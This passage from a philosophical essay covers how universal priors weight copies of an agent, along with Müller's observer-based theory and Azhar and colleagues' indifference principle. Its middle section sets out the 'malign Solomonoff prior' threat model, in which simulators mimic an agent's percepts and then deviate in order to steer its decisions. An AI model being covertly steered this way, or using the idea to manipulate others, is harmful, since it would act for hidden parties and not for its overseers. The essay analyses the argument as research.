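A universal prior over experience weights each stream of experience by summing 2^(−program length) over all programs that output it. Two programs may generate the same world but output the experiences of different copies of the agent. If those copies have had identical experiences so far, the programs' outputs so far are also identical, and their weights add up. The prior doesn't represent which copy the agent is.

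The copies separate when their experiences differ. In the company's test, this happens after the program makes its choice, when one run receives the message "this was a test" and the other receives a delivery confirmation. Before the choice, the agent has one stream of experience with two possible continuations. Under this prior, asking which run the agent is in only means asking what it will perceive next. If reading off either run takes the same number of bits, each continuation has a probability of one half.

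Meulemans and colleagues' universes are close to this third kind of object. Each is a distribution over one agent's actions and percepts, so its shortest program must already locate that agent and output its percepts. Adding separate bits for the agent's location would count that information twice. In the worked count of the first section, the program included the agent's code explicitly, so it could refer to the agent with almost no extra bits. A program that produces the agent from simple laws needs extra bits to specify the agent's location.

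If an agent never meets or hears about a copy, the agent's actions and percepts have the same distribution whether or not the copy exists, so by this definition the two worlds are one universe. The argument from simplicity therefore applies only to copies that affect what the agent perceives, as the other player in a game does. An agent that also cares about distant copies it will never hear from needs a prior over more than its own experience.

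In *Law without law*, Müller (2019) starts from the observer's state and does not assume an external world. He represents the observer's memory and current observations as a finite binary string, and postulates that a version of the universal prior fixes the chances of the next state given the present one. He means these to be objective chances rather than the observer's beliefs, just as an insect about to crawl over the edge of a table has a high chance of falling even if it expects nothing. Müller proves that, in the long run, observers will seem to themselves to live in an external world with simple probabilistic laws.

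On this view, the chance of having a particular next experience depends only on the observer's present state, so the number of copies has no influence of its own. If someone scans a person and starts a thousand simulations, the chance that the person's next experience is inside a simulation depends on how compressible that experience is, given the person's present state.

### Copies in other worlds' simulations

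The sum over programs includes some that produce the agent's experience indirectly. Suppose the inhabitants of another simple world simulate the agent's world on a computer. A program can run their world, find the simulation and read off what the simulated agent perceives. The simulated agent has the same policy and history as the original, so it is a copy, and this program adds to the weight of the agent's experience.

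*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, an essay based on an argument by Paul Christiano, warns that these inhabitants might use their simulations to influence the agent. They could reproduce the agent's real percepts until an important decision and then change what happens next. An agent that put most of its weight on the simulations would expect the changed outcome and might act as the simulators wanted.

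One objection is that a program that predicts correctly and then deviates should be longer than one that continues to predict correctly. That was true of the mirrored loading bay, where the program had to specify when to make the exception. According to the essay, the program here instead contains the laws of a world whose inhabitants form the plan themselves, so the deviation doesn't make the program longer.

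*Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* quotes Dai's count of the bits in two programs, each consisting of physical laws, starting conditions and a pointer. The program for the agent's real surroundings has a pointer to the right planet, while the program for a simulation has the starting conditions of the simulators' world and a pointer to the simulation. If the laws are the same and the other parts have similar lengths, one simulation has about as much weight as the real planet, and a trillion simulations together have about a trillion times as much.

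This advantage is limited, because all the simulations together can't outweigh the simulators' world, but it can still be large. If that world and the real agent's world have equal weight, and finding the real agent takes 111 bits, as in Hutter's estimate, the simulations could outweigh the real agent by a factor of up to 2¹¹¹, far more than a trillion (about 2⁴⁰).

The advantage depends on simulators choosing their targets. A program for the real world has to find a decision-maker among stars and dust clouds, while simulators would simulate mainly decision-makers. But if the simulators' physics differs from the agent's, the program for their world has to describe that physics. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* suggests about 16 bytes (128 bits) for an inhabited world based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000 bytes.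 The 128-bit estimate is already higher than Hutter's 111 bits, but his figure covers only picking out a person, and reading off that person's experience may take many more bits. Nobody has measured either total well enough to say which program is shorter.

There are also doubts about whether anyone would run the simulations. The prior doesn't penalise long running times, but the simulators would have to use real resources. They would need to evolve fairly early in their world, because a pointer to a very late time may be long, and they would have to care about worlds they can never visit. Different simulators might want opposite things and cancel out each other's influence. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* replies that weights fall so steeply with length that one simple world may dominate.

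Experience should also count against the simulations, because each time an important decision passes and nothing strange happens, the agent can rule out the ones that would have intervened. Dai answers that simulators could start new simulations from the agent's actual history, so the simulations' total weight need not fall. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* points out that moments with short descriptions must eventually become rare, which would let the agent learn that it isn't in such a simulation, though this might take many years. Its author once rejected Christiano's argument and now finds no obvious logical flaw in it, but guesses that the universal prior isn't malign in practice.

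In the discussion below that post, one participant proposes a prior limited to short programs that finish quickly. Another objects that the time limit would probably exclude our own world too, so the best remaining program might be an efficient predictor with goals of its own. A third suggests that an agent could refuse to respond to this kind of pressure, so simulators would have no reason to apply it. The reply is that the agent must first recognise the pressure, and can only do so using that same prior. To the agent, a malign hypothesis would look like an ordinary belief about the consequences of its actions.

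Simulated copies are a problem for the argument about cooperation because they satisfy every condition used so far. A prior that gives weight to copies because they have short descriptions can't exclude these copies on the ground that their makers have bad intentions.

### Indifference among copies

Azhar and colleagues defend equal weights for copies. They consider observers at particular instants and group together those who believe exactly the same things about themselves and their surroundings. An observer should make predictions as if someone had chosen her at random from all the observers in her group, across all the worlds that a theory allows. If the theory gives world U a probability of P(U), and U contains n(U) such observers, the probability that she is in U is

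P(U) n(U) / Σ P(V) n(V)

where the sum runs over all the possible worlds V. For example, suppose one world has a probability of 1/3 and contains one such observer, while another has a probability of 2/3 and contains two. The observer should give the second world a probability of 4/5.

They argue partly from bets. In an example from the physicist Alexander Vilenkin, everyone at a conference wears a hat they can't see, and 80% of the hats are white. If everyone assumes they are typical and bets on white, 80% win, compared with half if they bet at random. Azhar and colleagues prove more generally that assuming one is typical maximises the expected fraction of observers who draw correct conclusions. By that standard, the copies in the four rooms were wrong to favour the first room.

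James Hartle and Mark Srednicki had called this kind of reasoning a selection fallacy, because nobody chose us at random. Azhar and colleagues reply with a thought experiment about five clones in numbered rooms. Each clone has a creation number, given by the order in which it was made, and a second number assigned at random, but knows neither. Suppose the clones can bet on either number, losing $1 if wrong and winning $10 if right. If each clone is cloned again and the bets are repeated 100 times, 99.77% of the final clones come out ahead whichever number they bet on. The clones cannot tell which list of results came from the random process, so it is hard to see why only one of the lists should justify a probability of 1/5.

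Hartle and Srednicki allow a theory to include unequal probabilities for where we are. Azhar and colleagues object that this could rescue almost any theory. If a theory implies that an observation is extremely rare, its supporters can declare that we are probably among the rare observers who make it. The location rule also uses unequal probabilities, but it penalizes a theory for the bits needed to specify which copy we are. Specifying one copy among 2²⁰ equally accessible ones takes 20 bits, which is the same penalty that indifference would impose. The location rule and indifference disagree only when some copies have shorter addresses than others.

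The difference becomes large with Boltzmann brains, which form by chance fluctuations and may briefly have the same memories as an ordinary person. In a world that lasts long enough, they could vastly outnumber ordinary observers. Indifference then implies that the agent is almost certainly one of them. Azhar and colleagues conclude that theories predicting such a world are useless to science, because a Boltzmann brain has no reason to trust its memory or its reasoning. Under the location rule, ordinary observers might keep most of the weight, since a brain at an arbitrary point in an immense future probably has a very long address. The rule also works in infinite worlds, whereas Azhar and colleagues restrict their argument to finite ones and leave open how to compare infinite numbers of observers.

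Counting observers only among the worlds that a single theory allows avoids the presumptuous philosopher, because a theory then doesn't gain probability over its rivals by predicting more observers. This works if we can say where one theory ends and another begins, but a universal prior is a weighted list of programs and doesn't group them into theories. With the same 32-to-1 odds, m stays at 0.03 if the lonely and crowded worlds are rival theories, but rises to 0.99997 if they are two possible outcomes of one theory, because the number of copies then counts.
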